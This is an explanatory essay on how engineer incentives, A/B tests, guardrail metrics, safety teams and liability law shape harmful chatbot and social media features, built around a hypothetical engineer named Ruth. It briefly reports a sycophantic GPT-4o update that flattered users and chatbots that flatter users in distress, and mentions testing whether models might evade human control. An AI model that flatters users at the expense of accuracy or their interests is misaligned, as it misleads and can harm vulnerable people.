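# Engineer incentives, internal safety teams and corporate liability for harmful AI products

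## How technology companies set goals, grade engineers and answer for harm

Technology companies use measurements to decide much of what they build. Executives set numerical targets, product teams test changes on live users, and managers grade engineers on the results. Many of the metrics track how much people use the product. Critics blame this system for social media feeds that keep teenagers online for hours and for chatbots that flatter users in distress. Defenders answer that people return to a product because it helps them, and that companies employ safety staff to catch cases where it causes harm. When a product injures someone, liability law determines whether the company must pay. Liability often doesn't match harm, because a product can hurt people who cannot win compensation in court, and a company can owe a penalty for a misleading advertisement that injured nobody.

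A hypothetical example illustrates how a company's targets can lead to a lawsuit. Ruth, an engineer at a company that runs a popular chatbot, thinks the chatbot should end its replies with a personal question drawn from earlier conversations, such as how yesterday's job interview went. Many users will find this considerate, but some, especially lonely ones, may also find it hard to stop chatting.

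### From a company goal to a team goal

The executives of Ruth's company want 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This goal comes from a real memo that the head of ChatGPT sent to staff in October 2025, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

Companies often pass such a goal down through objectives and key results (OKRs), a method Google adopted from Intel. Google's *Set goals with OKRs* recommends three to five objectives, each with about three measurable key results that staff later grade from 0 to 1.0. Google hopes for an average of 0.6 to 0.7 because it thinks a team that achieves everything aimed too low. A team's objectives should connect to at least one of the company's, but need not mirror them all. Ruth's team is responsible for the chatbot's conversational style. For its key result, it chooses a 2% rise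 in the share of users who return the next day.

Both targets use engagement metrics such as time spent, daily users, sessions and replies, which measure how much people use a product. Specialists often define engagement more narrowly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, uses "engagement" for what a user does to a single item, such as a click or a like, and "retention" for the choice to open the platform at all. The difference matters when a company describes itself. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. That is a retention measure, and also an engagement metric in the broad sense.

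"The company maximises engagement" can also mean several things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels. A topline goal, such as daily users, covers a team or the whole company. A team may also have a goal over six to twelve months, which analysts check against a holdout group that never received the new features. The company uses a launch metric to judge one experiment over a week or two. The lowest level is the weights inside the algorithm, such as how much a predicted click counts when software ranks a feed. Short and long measurements can give opposite results. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer corrections for low-quality content. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

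### The A/B test

After Ruth builds her feature, her team runs an A/B test. Software randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and analysts compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the change.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A test typically gives 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and lasts a week. Meta looks at two main numbers. For "engagement breadth", analysts take the share of periods in the week (days, say) in which each user engaged at all, and average it over the group. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. For either number, the reported gain is

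Lift (%) = 100 × (test mean ÷ control mean − 1).

If users of the current model are active on 30% of days and users of the new one on 31.5%, the lift in breadth is 5%. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 beat their baselines, with lifts of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues say openly that Meta optimised these models directly for engagement. A model reached the public only after it passed separate safety tests, which consisted of automated checks and a review by red-teamers, testers who try to provoke bad behaviour.

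Ruth's test runs for two weeks. Daily users rise by 1.2% and replies per user by 4%. An analyst also notices that the share of users with a session longer than three hours has gone from 0.40% to 0.46%.

### Guardrails and the launch decision

A guardrail metric is a measure that a product change must not worsen, even if the change helps the main goal. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrails to decide on changes. A change should significantly improve at least one success metric and pass every guardrail. It passes a guardrail if the data rule out a decline larger than a margin fixed beforehand. Spotify also checks for significant declines in any metric and for faults in the experiment itself.

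Ruling out a fall is stricter than failing to see one. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, a paper from Meta, criticise the rule that most platforms apply to changes meant to leave the numbers flat, such as a code migration. The platform approves the change if the confidence interval around its effect includes zero, so a small and noisy test passes easily. They propose to calculate an expected loss instead: the chance that the change lowers the metric, times the average size of the drop if it does. For an estimated effect *m* with standard error *s*,

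expected loss = *s* φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Take two tests that both estimate an effect of exactly zero. With a standard error of 0.5% the expected loss is about 0.2%; with a standard error of 3% it is about 1.2%. The common rule approves both changes. Alcain and colleagues would launch the first and block the second, since they send a change to review from 0.3% and block it above 1%. They chose the blocking line to match what an expert committee had decided on 17 past experiments, only three of which it had blocked, so the exact numbers rest on little.

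"Loss" in that formula means a drop in a metric the company cares about. Spotify's sample guardrail is similar. It tracks minutes of podcast listening, which a push for music might reduce. A guardrail protects users only if someone has chosen to measure something that matters to them. A breach does not always stop a change. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on automating the development of recommender systems, describes a policy that sends breaches to human reviewers, who may still approve the change if the gain is large enough.

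Ruth's guardrails cover crashes, response time, the share of replies with a thumbs-down, and the share that the safety filter flags. Her feature passes all four, but nobody set a guardrail for very long sessions. At the launch meeting, a safety reviewer brings up the three-hour figure and says that some transcripts sound clingy. The reviewer can only advise, because she has no launch veto (the authority to stop or delay a release). The product director weighs the measured gain against a worry that nobody has measured, and ships the feature.

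OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its in-house experts had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new model went through at the time: automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with these experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. The update did well in the automated evaluations and with the A/B users. It turned out to be markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that A/B users of this version had been more likely to come back daily. OpenAI has since said that the launch was the wrong call and promised to let behaviour problems block a release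 even when the A/B results look good.

### The performance review and the promotion case

Some months later Ruth has her performance review, which sets her bonus and affects her chances of promotion. Ryan Peterman, who writes a newsletter for software engineers and has been on both sides of such reviews, describes the usual steps in large technology companies. The engineer lists her impact over the past six to twelve months, and colleagues send in feedback. Her manager proposes a rating. A group of managers then compares cases in a "calibration" meeting and decides the final rating, which may differ from the proposal. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Meta planned two reviews a year, with four grades that determine bonuses.

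Google cautions that OKR grades are not an evaluation of the person, though they can summarise what someone worked on and contributed. Ruth puts the 1.2% at the top of her list.

For a promotion, an engineer needs a longer case, which Peterman notes covers all her past work and must show that she already behaves like an engineer at the next level. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, publishes its own rules. Its *Promotions and Transfers* asks for a document of at most three pages with the candidate's three most impactful results, why each matters to the company (a link to an OKR, for example), her part in it, and evidence that she acted on the company's values. GitLab's *Promotion Document Style Guide* recommends numbers over adjectives. The achievements in its model sentences include a 25% rise in monthly page views and a cut in loading time, so the number need not be an engagement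 metric.

Ruth's document credits her with about a quarter of the company's annual growth goal. The claim is true, and managers in other departments can understand it immediately. The document omits the three-hour sessions because the form has no place for them.

### Who does the safety work

The reviewer at the launch meeting belongs to what management writers call an internal risk function. This is a group of staff, separate from those who build and sell the company's products, whose job is to find and limit the harm those products may do. Companies divide this work under four common names, which they use loosely.

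Integrity teams consist mostly of engineers and data scientists. They work on the system as a whole, such as by building classifiers for spam and fake accounts or changing a feed's ranking so that clickbait spreads less. Trust and safety teams, which include policy specialists, moderators and investigators, write the rules for users and enforce them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm.

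Responsible AI teams examine whether a model is fair to different groups, whether anyone can explain its outputs and what its documentation records. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work. In the earlier studies, individual advocates typically improvised it. Studies from 2023 on describe specialised jobs for engineers, designers, ethicists and policy analysts. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so they are better evidence of what practitioners report than of what their work achieved. Frontier safety teams, the newest of the four, employ machine-learning researchers alongside experts in fields such as biology and computer security. They test whether a powerful new model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and whether it might evade human control.

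None of them covers Ruth's feature, because it breaks no content rule, treats no group unfairly and helps nobody build a weapon. OpenAI described a similar gap in its own process, where the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and no launch test tracked sycophancy.

### How a company answers for harm

Suppose a nineteen-year-old spends most nights for three months talking to Ruth's chatbot, drops his friends and ends up in hospital. His family sues in the United States, where the details of the law vary by state.

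To prove negligence, the family must show that the company owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it, and caused his injury as a result. The lawyers would argue over what a careful company would have done about the three-hour sessions. Causation may be harder to prove, since he could have been isolated before he opened the app.

A design defect claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes its maker liable for the injury it causes, in many states even if the maker took care. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Others weigh its risks against its benefits, and often want to see a safer design that the maker could have used. The family can point to the version without personal questions, which half of the people in the A/B test were using. The company may reply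 that software is not legally a "product", and courts have disagreed on this.

A failure-to-warn claim covers dangers that the maker knew or should have known about and that users would not notice. A clear warning might defeat the claim without any change to the feature.

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A state attorney general can usually enforce it without waiting for an injured user to sue, and can seek a penalty for each violation. If Ruth's company had advertised the chatbot as good for mental health while its own data suggested otherwise, the advertisement itself could have violated the law.

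A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Early cases involved things like blocked roads and fouled rivers. Local governments have sued opioid companies for public nuisance, and school districts have sued social media platforms, to recover the cost of dealing with the damage. Courts have disagreed on whether the doctrine applies to products.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish bad conduct. The plaintiff typically has to prove malice, fraud or a conscious disregard for the safety of others; ordinary carelessness is not enough. In California, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger, so the director's knowledge would count for more than Ruth's.

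In these cases the company normally pays, not Ruth. It sold the product, and the law also holds employers responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. It also has the money and the insurance. A plaintiff could in principle sue Ruth for her own negligence but would gain little, and California, for example, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their work. Ruth may also have spent her bonus and left the company before a court reaches a judgment.

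Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, from 1996, shapes how plaintiffs frame these cases. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which defeats many claims over what users post. Plaintiffs therefore target what the company itself built, such as autoplay, notifications, recommendation systems and weak age checks. After a fatal high-speed crash, a federal appeals court in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the claim concerned Snap's design and did not depend on anyone's post. Cases against Meta over its design later reached verdicts. Section 230 fits chatbots less well because the company's own model writes the replies, though courts have had fewer chances to settle that point.

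### Four positions

People who study or litigate these products disagree about what could have changed Ruth's story. Some think incentives drive the harm, because engineers build what their reviews and promotions reward, and that Ruth would have built something else under different criteria. Others blame leaders' goals and competition, and expect that if Ruth hadn't built the feature, a company set on 5% growth would have had another engineer do it. A third group thinks an internal team can contain the harm if it has real power, such as a veto for the reviewer at the launch meeting. A fourth thinks only outside pressure works, from courts, regulators, independent auditors and employees who go public.

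## The case that promotion and pay rules push engineers toward engagement

Ruth's bonus and promotion depend on metrics that rise when people chat more, and her review doesn't penalize her when some of them chat too much. The argument that incentives drive harm is much older than social media, and it doesn't assume that anyone at Ruth's company wishes lonely users ill. If most engineers respond to these incentives even a little, thousands of small product decisions will favor more chatting.

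### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the argument its best-known form in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Kerr argued that people find out what their organisation rewards and do that, often at the expense of what the organisation says it wants. For example, universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. Kerr also described an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay claims accurately and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, so the staff learned to overpay when in doubt.

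Engagement metrics can be lopsided in the same way. A user who finds the chatbot dull and leaves shows up as a loss in the next A/B test, while compulsive use shows up as a gain as long as the harm isn't measured.

Kerr blamed managers' fondness for objective measures and for work they can easily see. He also allowed that organisations are sometimes hypocritical, rewarding exactly what they want and only professing to hope for something else. His essay relies more on examples than on tests, and later writers disputed its lesson. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and can then be wise to reward one and merely hope for the other. Applied to a chatbot company, their argument might be that engineers already care about users and need financial incentives only to make them care about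 growth. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) instead criticises researchers on accounting and control for treating measurement and pay as enough to obtain a behaviour, and for neglecting the other levers that companies use.

A recent case at Meta involved the use of AI tools rather than engagement. Long Yue (龙, 2026) reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* that Meta began requiring its engineers to use AI tools in 2026 and added their token consumption to the hundreds of measures in its performance system. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Some employees assumed that heavy use would earn a good rating and deliberately ran up their usage, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". In April Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff not to use the tools for their own sake. In September two executives told engineers that managers would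 not judge anyone's impact by token counts or adoption dashboards.

Meta disputes part of this story. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson told *WIRED* the company had always judged people by their contributions, though some employees saw it differently. If Meta is right, its engineers chased a number that did not count toward their evaluations. The company also corrected the problem in less than a year. It had an obvious reason to, since computing power costs money, but it faces no comparable bill for the hours a lonely user spends with a chatbot.

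### How a strong reward drains effort from unmeasured work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out mathematically when a reward for one task damages another. They begin with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that in 1989 a South Carolina teacher was caught trying to improve her own rating by giving her pupils the answers to a statewide test.

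Suppose Ruth divides her effort between growth work, *t*₁, which raises replies and daily users, and safety work, *t*₂, such as reading the transcripts of very long sessions. Her employer sees only a noisy measure of each: *x*₁ = *t*₁ + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *t*₂ + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are random errors. It pays her

*w* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂,

which is a salary *a* plus a bonus at the rate *b*₁ for measured growth and *b*₂ for measured safety. Effort costs her *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) in time and fatigue, and she dislikes uncertain pay. If the two errors are independent, the job is worth

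*a* + *b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*r*(*b*₁²σ₁² + *b*₂²σ₂²)

to her in money. Here *r* stands for her aversion to risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances of the errors. The last term is what she would give up to remove the gamble from her bonus.

Ruth adds growth work until a little more of it would cost her as much as the bonus it earns, so *b*₁ = ∂*C*/∂*t*₁. She treats safety work in the same way, so *b*₂ = ∂*C*/∂*t*₂. Her employer chooses the rates knowing this, and must compensate her for risk, which makes a bonus on a noisy measure expensive. If growth and safety work did not compete for her effort, the best rate for either would be

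*b* = *B*′ ÷ (1 + *r C*″σ²),

where *B*′ is the value to the company of a little more of that work and *C*″ is how quickly Ruth's cost rises as she does more. Say that *r C*″σ² comes to 0.25 for growth work. The company should then pass on 80% of the value to her. If the errors in the safety measure are six times as large, the variance is 36 times as large, the same term comes to 9, and the best rate falls to 10%.

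Poor measurement alone therefore gives safety work a weak reward. The damage comes when the two kinds of work compete for Ruth's effort, as an example with invented numbers can show. Let her cost be

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 3*t*₁ − 3*t*₂,

with effort in days per week. The negative terms mean that she likes some of each kind of work and would do it without a bonus. The *t*₁*t*₂ term means that more growth work makes safety work more tiring, and the reverse. Nobody can measure safety work, so *b*₂ = 0.

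| Bonus rate on growth (*b*₁) | Growth work | Safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 days | 2 days | 4 days |
| 1.5 | 4 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| 3 | 6 days | 0 days | 6 days |

The growth bonus makes Ruth work more in total, so a manager who looks only at output may be delighted with it. But she no longer does any safety work, although she still enjoys it and nobody told her to stop.

An engagement metric can make matters worse because safety work may directly lower it. Suppose each day Ruth spends limiting very long sessions cancels the measured gain from half a day of growth work. Safety work then reduces her growth bonus, and a bonus rate of 1.5 is enough to reduce her safety work to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for this, since one activity can affect the measure of another.

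Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a worker can move effort freely between tasks, any bonus on the measured task, however small, draws all the effort there. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would earn it by skimping on care and courtesy, which no contract can easily specify. Company-owned fast-food restaurants fit the same pattern, as their managers typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales.

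On this theory, a company that values safety but cannot measure it should pay engineers mostly by salary. A company that pays large bonuses on engagement has either made the mistake Kerr described or does not value safety much. A company can place little value on safety without ill will, because *B* in the model counts only benefits to the company. The harm to the teenager in hospital counts only if he, his family or a regulator can make the company pay, or if his story drives customers away.

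### Where the model may not fit

The argument assumes that growth and safety work compete. Where they help each other, a bonus for growth increases both kinds of work, and the model's recommendation reverses to a larger bonus. For example, an engineer who clears spam out of a feed may well improve retention too. Competition for time may also be weakening. According to the September memo at Meta, engineers make 93% of code changes with help from AI agents, so they may be able to hand some of the safety work to an agent. That would not remove the conflict when a safety fix lowers the growth metric itself.

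The argument also depends on safety being hard to measure, but sometimes it is easier than it looks. The analyst on Ruth's team found the rise in three-hour sessions without looking for it. If the team had made long sessions a guardrail metric, the company could have held Ruth to it or even paid her for improving it. Isolation and dependence are harder to count, and may appear months after a two-week test has ended.

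Holmstrom and Milgrom also explicitly assume that people do some unrewarded work willingly, because otherwise a fixed wage would produce no effort. If Ruth cared only about money, scrapping her growth bonus would not make her read a single transcript, while the bonus might have little effect on her if she cared a great deal about her users. The model cannot show how strongly engineers' consciences resist their pay incentives, so that has to be established with evidence.

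Finally, pay in the model rises linearly with the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom defended this in earlier work for people who adjust their effort continuously as results accumulate. They think it best describes piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit that they apply it beyond those cases. An engineer's pay at a large technology company changes in steps, through a few grades, a calibration meeting and a promotion every few years.

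Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered how to split tasks between two workers, and concluded that one should do the easily measured tasks on strong incentives and the other should do the rest on weak ones. Under this split, Ruth would keep her growth bonus, and a colleague on a flat salary would check the long sessions. But this only works for tasks that can be separated, and Ruth would still decide how the chatbot ends its replies even if a colleague read the transcripts.

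### What the bonus is worth

Meta's new review system, Checkpoint, allows a rough estimate of the incentive. Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026) reports that an internal memo gave each of the four grades an expected share of staff and an individual bonus multiplier. The last column below assumes an engineer with a target bonus of $30,000 a year who gets the same grade in both of the year's reviews.

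| Grade | Expected share of staff | Multiplier | Bonus on an assumed $30,000 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% | $60,000 |
| Excellent | about 70% | 115% | $34,500 |
| Needs improvement | about 7% | 50% | $15,000 |
| Not meeting expectations | about 3% | 0% | $0 |

The bonuses for the top two grades differ by $25,500. Suppose the engineer can either ship a feature that raises daily users or spend the time on a safety fix that will lower them slightly. Assume that the feature gives a 30% chance of "Outstanding" and the fix a 10% chance, with "Excellent" as the alternative in both cases. Choosing the fix then lowers the engineer's expected bonus by 20% of $25,500, or $5,100. That reduces it from $42,150 to $37,050, or by about 12%.

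A well-paid engineer with a conscience might accept that. The fix would cost half as much if it affected only one of the two reviews, and even an "Excellent" rating pays more than the target. But Meta also bases its yearly share grants on the average of the two ratings, and it planned a further award, with a 300% multiplier, for a small number of employees. Employees with the lowest ratings may lose their jobs. Angelo notes that in 2025 the company cut about 5% of its workforce, roughly 3,000 people, and targeted low performers. Promotion could matter more than any bonus. If moving up a level adds $60,000 a year (another assumed figure) and the safety fix delays it by six months, the engineer loses $30,000.

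The scale does not mention engagement. The memo reserves "Outstanding" for "outsized impact", and under the September guidance managers are to consider the quality and speed of an engineer's output and the difficulty and scope of the problems. A safety fix could in principle score well on all of these. According to heise's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*, Checkpoint can also draw on some 200 data points, including the number of errors in an engineer's code. The $5,100 therefore favours engagement work only if managers recognise impact more readily in growth figures than in prevented harm. The evidence that they do comes mainly from people who have worked under such systems.

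### What people inside the companies report

Former Google employees have complained for years that the company promotes people for launching things. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), the software engineer Michael Lynch described how this affected him. He had spent much of his time fixing bugs and adding tests to an old data system. A promotion committee of people who had never worked with him turned him down because it could not see the effect of his work. Lynch then began to consider whether each task would help his promotion case, and left bugs alone unless they threatened his launch. Steve Yegge, an engineer who left Google in 2018 after more than a decade, wrote that its incentives did not favour attention to customers. Noam Bardin, who ran the navigation app Waze inside Google until 2021, wrote that employees gained more financially from a promotion than from their product's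 growth.

These accounts come from people who had decided to leave, and Google overhauled its review process in 2022. Lynch's account is valuable because he describes how his own behaviour changed, including in ways that reflect badly on him. None of the three was writing about harm to users, unlike Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who has testified about Meta's treatment of teenagers. Bardin's complaint even weakens the case, since an employee who profits from promotion and not from growth has little reason to maximise anyone's screen time. Promotion rules that favour launches push engineers toward engagement only where the company judges launches by engagement, as Meta did with its AI characters.

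For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, who all worked in some way on the fairness or wider effects of AI products. Interviewees most often said that their organisations measured them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams tracked figures such as click rate and time spent, and people who worked with those teams often had to express the value of their own work in clicks, new users or churn (the share of users who leave). Performance reviews generally did not account for work on fairness or wider effects. Eleven of the 26 did this work in their own time on top of their official jobs, and some of the volunteers put their careers at risk.

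A few organisations in the sample had begun to reward such efforts, so the pattern was not universal even then. The interviewees were also an unusual group, because Rakova and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and looked for people already involved in responsible AI, who are more likely than most to notice when that work goes unrewarded. Only four worked in engineering. The interviewees' accounts predate ChatGPT by about three years, so they are best read as evidence of past practice.

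For the more recent *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, who set a product team's priorities and prepare its releases, and surveyed 303 people in related jobs. The participants used generative AI in their work or built it into products. One interviewee, under the pseudonym Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another, Jack, said that colleagues see only growth and speed in their OKRs (objectives and key results), and that this would change once management told employees how it would measure them on responsibility.

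Jae found it frightening that everyone was shipping AI features that nobody tracked or could audit. But Jae also complained about being unable to ship, and warned that stopping people from releasing products without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster. An engineer who misses a promotion because of a vague safety process may come to resent safety work, whatever the pay rules reward.

In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly. More named a lack of training (39%), a lack of resources or tools (46%) and uncertainty about what responsibility means (77%). If these answers are right, better rewards alone would leave many people unsure what to do. The survey also covers a much wider population than engineers who work on social media feeds or chatbots. About half of the respondents were product managers, nearly a quarter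 worked in product marketing, and only a fifth were in information technology.

Smith and colleagues also compared what respondents said about their workplaces with the precautions they said they had taken. After adjusting for industry and company size, they found that clear incentives were associated with six of eight practices, most strongly with resource-intensive ones such as audits. They found no significant link between incentives and protecting private data or documenting data and models, which one person can do with few resources. Commitment from leaders, written principles and formal policies were associated with all eight practices. These results fit reasonably well with the incentive view, on which people take small precautions unprompted but need someone to pay for the time that larger ones require, though they fit equally well with the view that leaders decide which precautions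 matter and incentives follow from those decisions.

Smith and colleagues' claim that the right conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy on generative AI tested their system with deliberate attacks, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43% of people with a policy did so, which is less than nine times the share. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it also cannot show whether incentives lead to audits or whether companies that take audits seriously tend to offer incentives too. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company forwarded the call for interviewees, with a promise that it would not see the data.

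Deng and colleagues give the broadest picture in their review of peer-reviewed work up to August 2025. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. More than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. People describe small teams, deadlines set by product groups, and resistance from leaders when a precaution would cost money or delay a launch. Some say colleagues avoid the work and choose projects with more resources. Startups seem to have an even harder time, since they worry about surviving and often have no dedicated staff.

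There are too many similar reports to dismiss the complaint as coming from a few unhappy people, but they cannot establish that pay and promotion rules cause harmful products. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees cannot say what they would have built under different rules. Evidence that fairness work gets low priority is also weaker than the incentive view needs, because a company can underfund that work without paying anyone to keep users online. Most of the studies concern fairness, explanations and documentation in older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues identify generative AI and the frontier laboratories as areas where researchers still know little. Other researchers have studied how much authority ethics teams have, which is a separate question from how companies reward engineers.

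Companies could test this better by assigning teams at random to different review criteria, as they already assign users to different versions of a product, then comparing what the teams build and how their users fare a year later. The closest evidence in the review concerns documentation. Early studies found that engineers seldom recorded how they had built and tested a model, partly because nobody rewarded them for it. In two later studies, some practitioners had documentation among their performance indicators and kept at it even though it took a lot of work. That suggests that a company can get more of a neglected task done once someone can count it. Other practitioners in the review worried that documentation was turning into a box-ticking exercise, much as Kerr would have expected when a company counts documents in the hope of getting careful work.

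## Whether engineers' rewards or leaders' goals decide what gets built

Senior leaders decide what performance reviews count. Ruth's growth bonus exists because executives wanted 5% more daily users and her managers divided up the target. Critics of the incentive argument therefore focus on leaders' goals. They expect new review criteria to change little while the target remains, because managers would still recognise whatever served it as "impact".

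These critics also doubt that individual engineers' consciences will make much difference. Suppose 20 people could build Ruth's feature and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and the company needs only one who agrees. But this argument is weaker against changing the pay rules, because that would affect all 20 at once. It also assumes that the executives know what they want built. In Ruth's case, they set a numerical target, and the personal questions were her idea.

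### Béjar's testimony

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, is probably the best-known witness for the view that leaders' goals decide what gets built. From 2009 to 2015 he ran the group responsible for keeping users safe, and reviewed product plans with Mark Zuckerberg and other executives every six months. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends had repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances on social media.

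*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a tool that Béjar's group built before 2015. It asked teenagers what had upset them and how they felt, then offered help. As the group improved the tool, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the questions rose from 11% to 82%. By 2019 the tool was gone, and colleagues whom Béjar calls motivated and talented had never heard of it. He blames the company's priorities, but promotion rules that favour launches could have had the same effect, since engineers gain little by maintaining somebody else's old tool.

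In October 2021 Arturo Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders about a gap between what Instagram measured and what its users said they experienced. In surveys, 51% of users said they had a bad experience in a given week. Only 1% of those reported the content, and only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down, which is about one in every 10,000 users. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, though an earlier version of the figures put this at 24.4%. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied with sympathy, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not reply.

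Béjar accepts that incentives matter. He told the senators that once Meta adopts a metric, the company gives employees "concrete incentives" to move it, and that Meta also uses metrics to decide how many people a department gets. But leaders choose the metrics, and he said that for Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". He therefore wanted regulators to make companies measure the harm that teenagers report and to make them publish the results, perhaps alongside their earnings. He did not expect this to cost Meta much revenue.

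Béjar repeated the argument in August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, where four states were suing Meta. Meta later settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Béjar testified that reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. He also testified that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for finding and checking users it suspected were under 13, although it was very good at detecting fake accounts. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), he traced all this to the culture that Zuckerberg created, which he thought only Zuckerberg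 could change.

Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his colleagues had been well qualified and that none of the safety problems he worked on had been solved. Meta's lawyer apparently wanted to show that the problems are hard. A company can indeed try to stop harassment and fail, but that difficulty doesn't explain a lack of staff. In an earlier trial in Los Angeles, Mosseri testified that Instagram had moved nine employees to its well-being team in 2019. California Insider reported that Béjar called the team "tragically understaffed" and said the company often moved its few members to other work.

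Béjar has testified against Meta in three trials, so he is not a neutral witness, and he left the company in 2021, so his account is not current. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified about a decision on "Take a Break", a feature that prompts people to stop after they have scrolled for a while. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that the team wanted it on by default for younger teenagers, because few people turn on an optional setting. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, meaning the metrics for how long and how often people use the apps.

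Here the engineers and analysts had proposed the safer product, and someone above them refused it. Meta made the feature a default for teenagers after it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024. Mosseri complained in court that the states' lawyer was judging Instagram by one feature out of many. Still, the episode is useful because Meta reversed its decision on almost the same proposal within about two years, and dozens of states sued it in between.

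### Zuckerberg's defence and the time-spent goals

Companies answer that both sets of critics misread usage. They argue that people return to a product because they find it valuable, so engineers who increase use are mostly increasing value. Zuckerberg defended this position under oath in Los Angeles in February 2026, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. The jury later found both companies liable.

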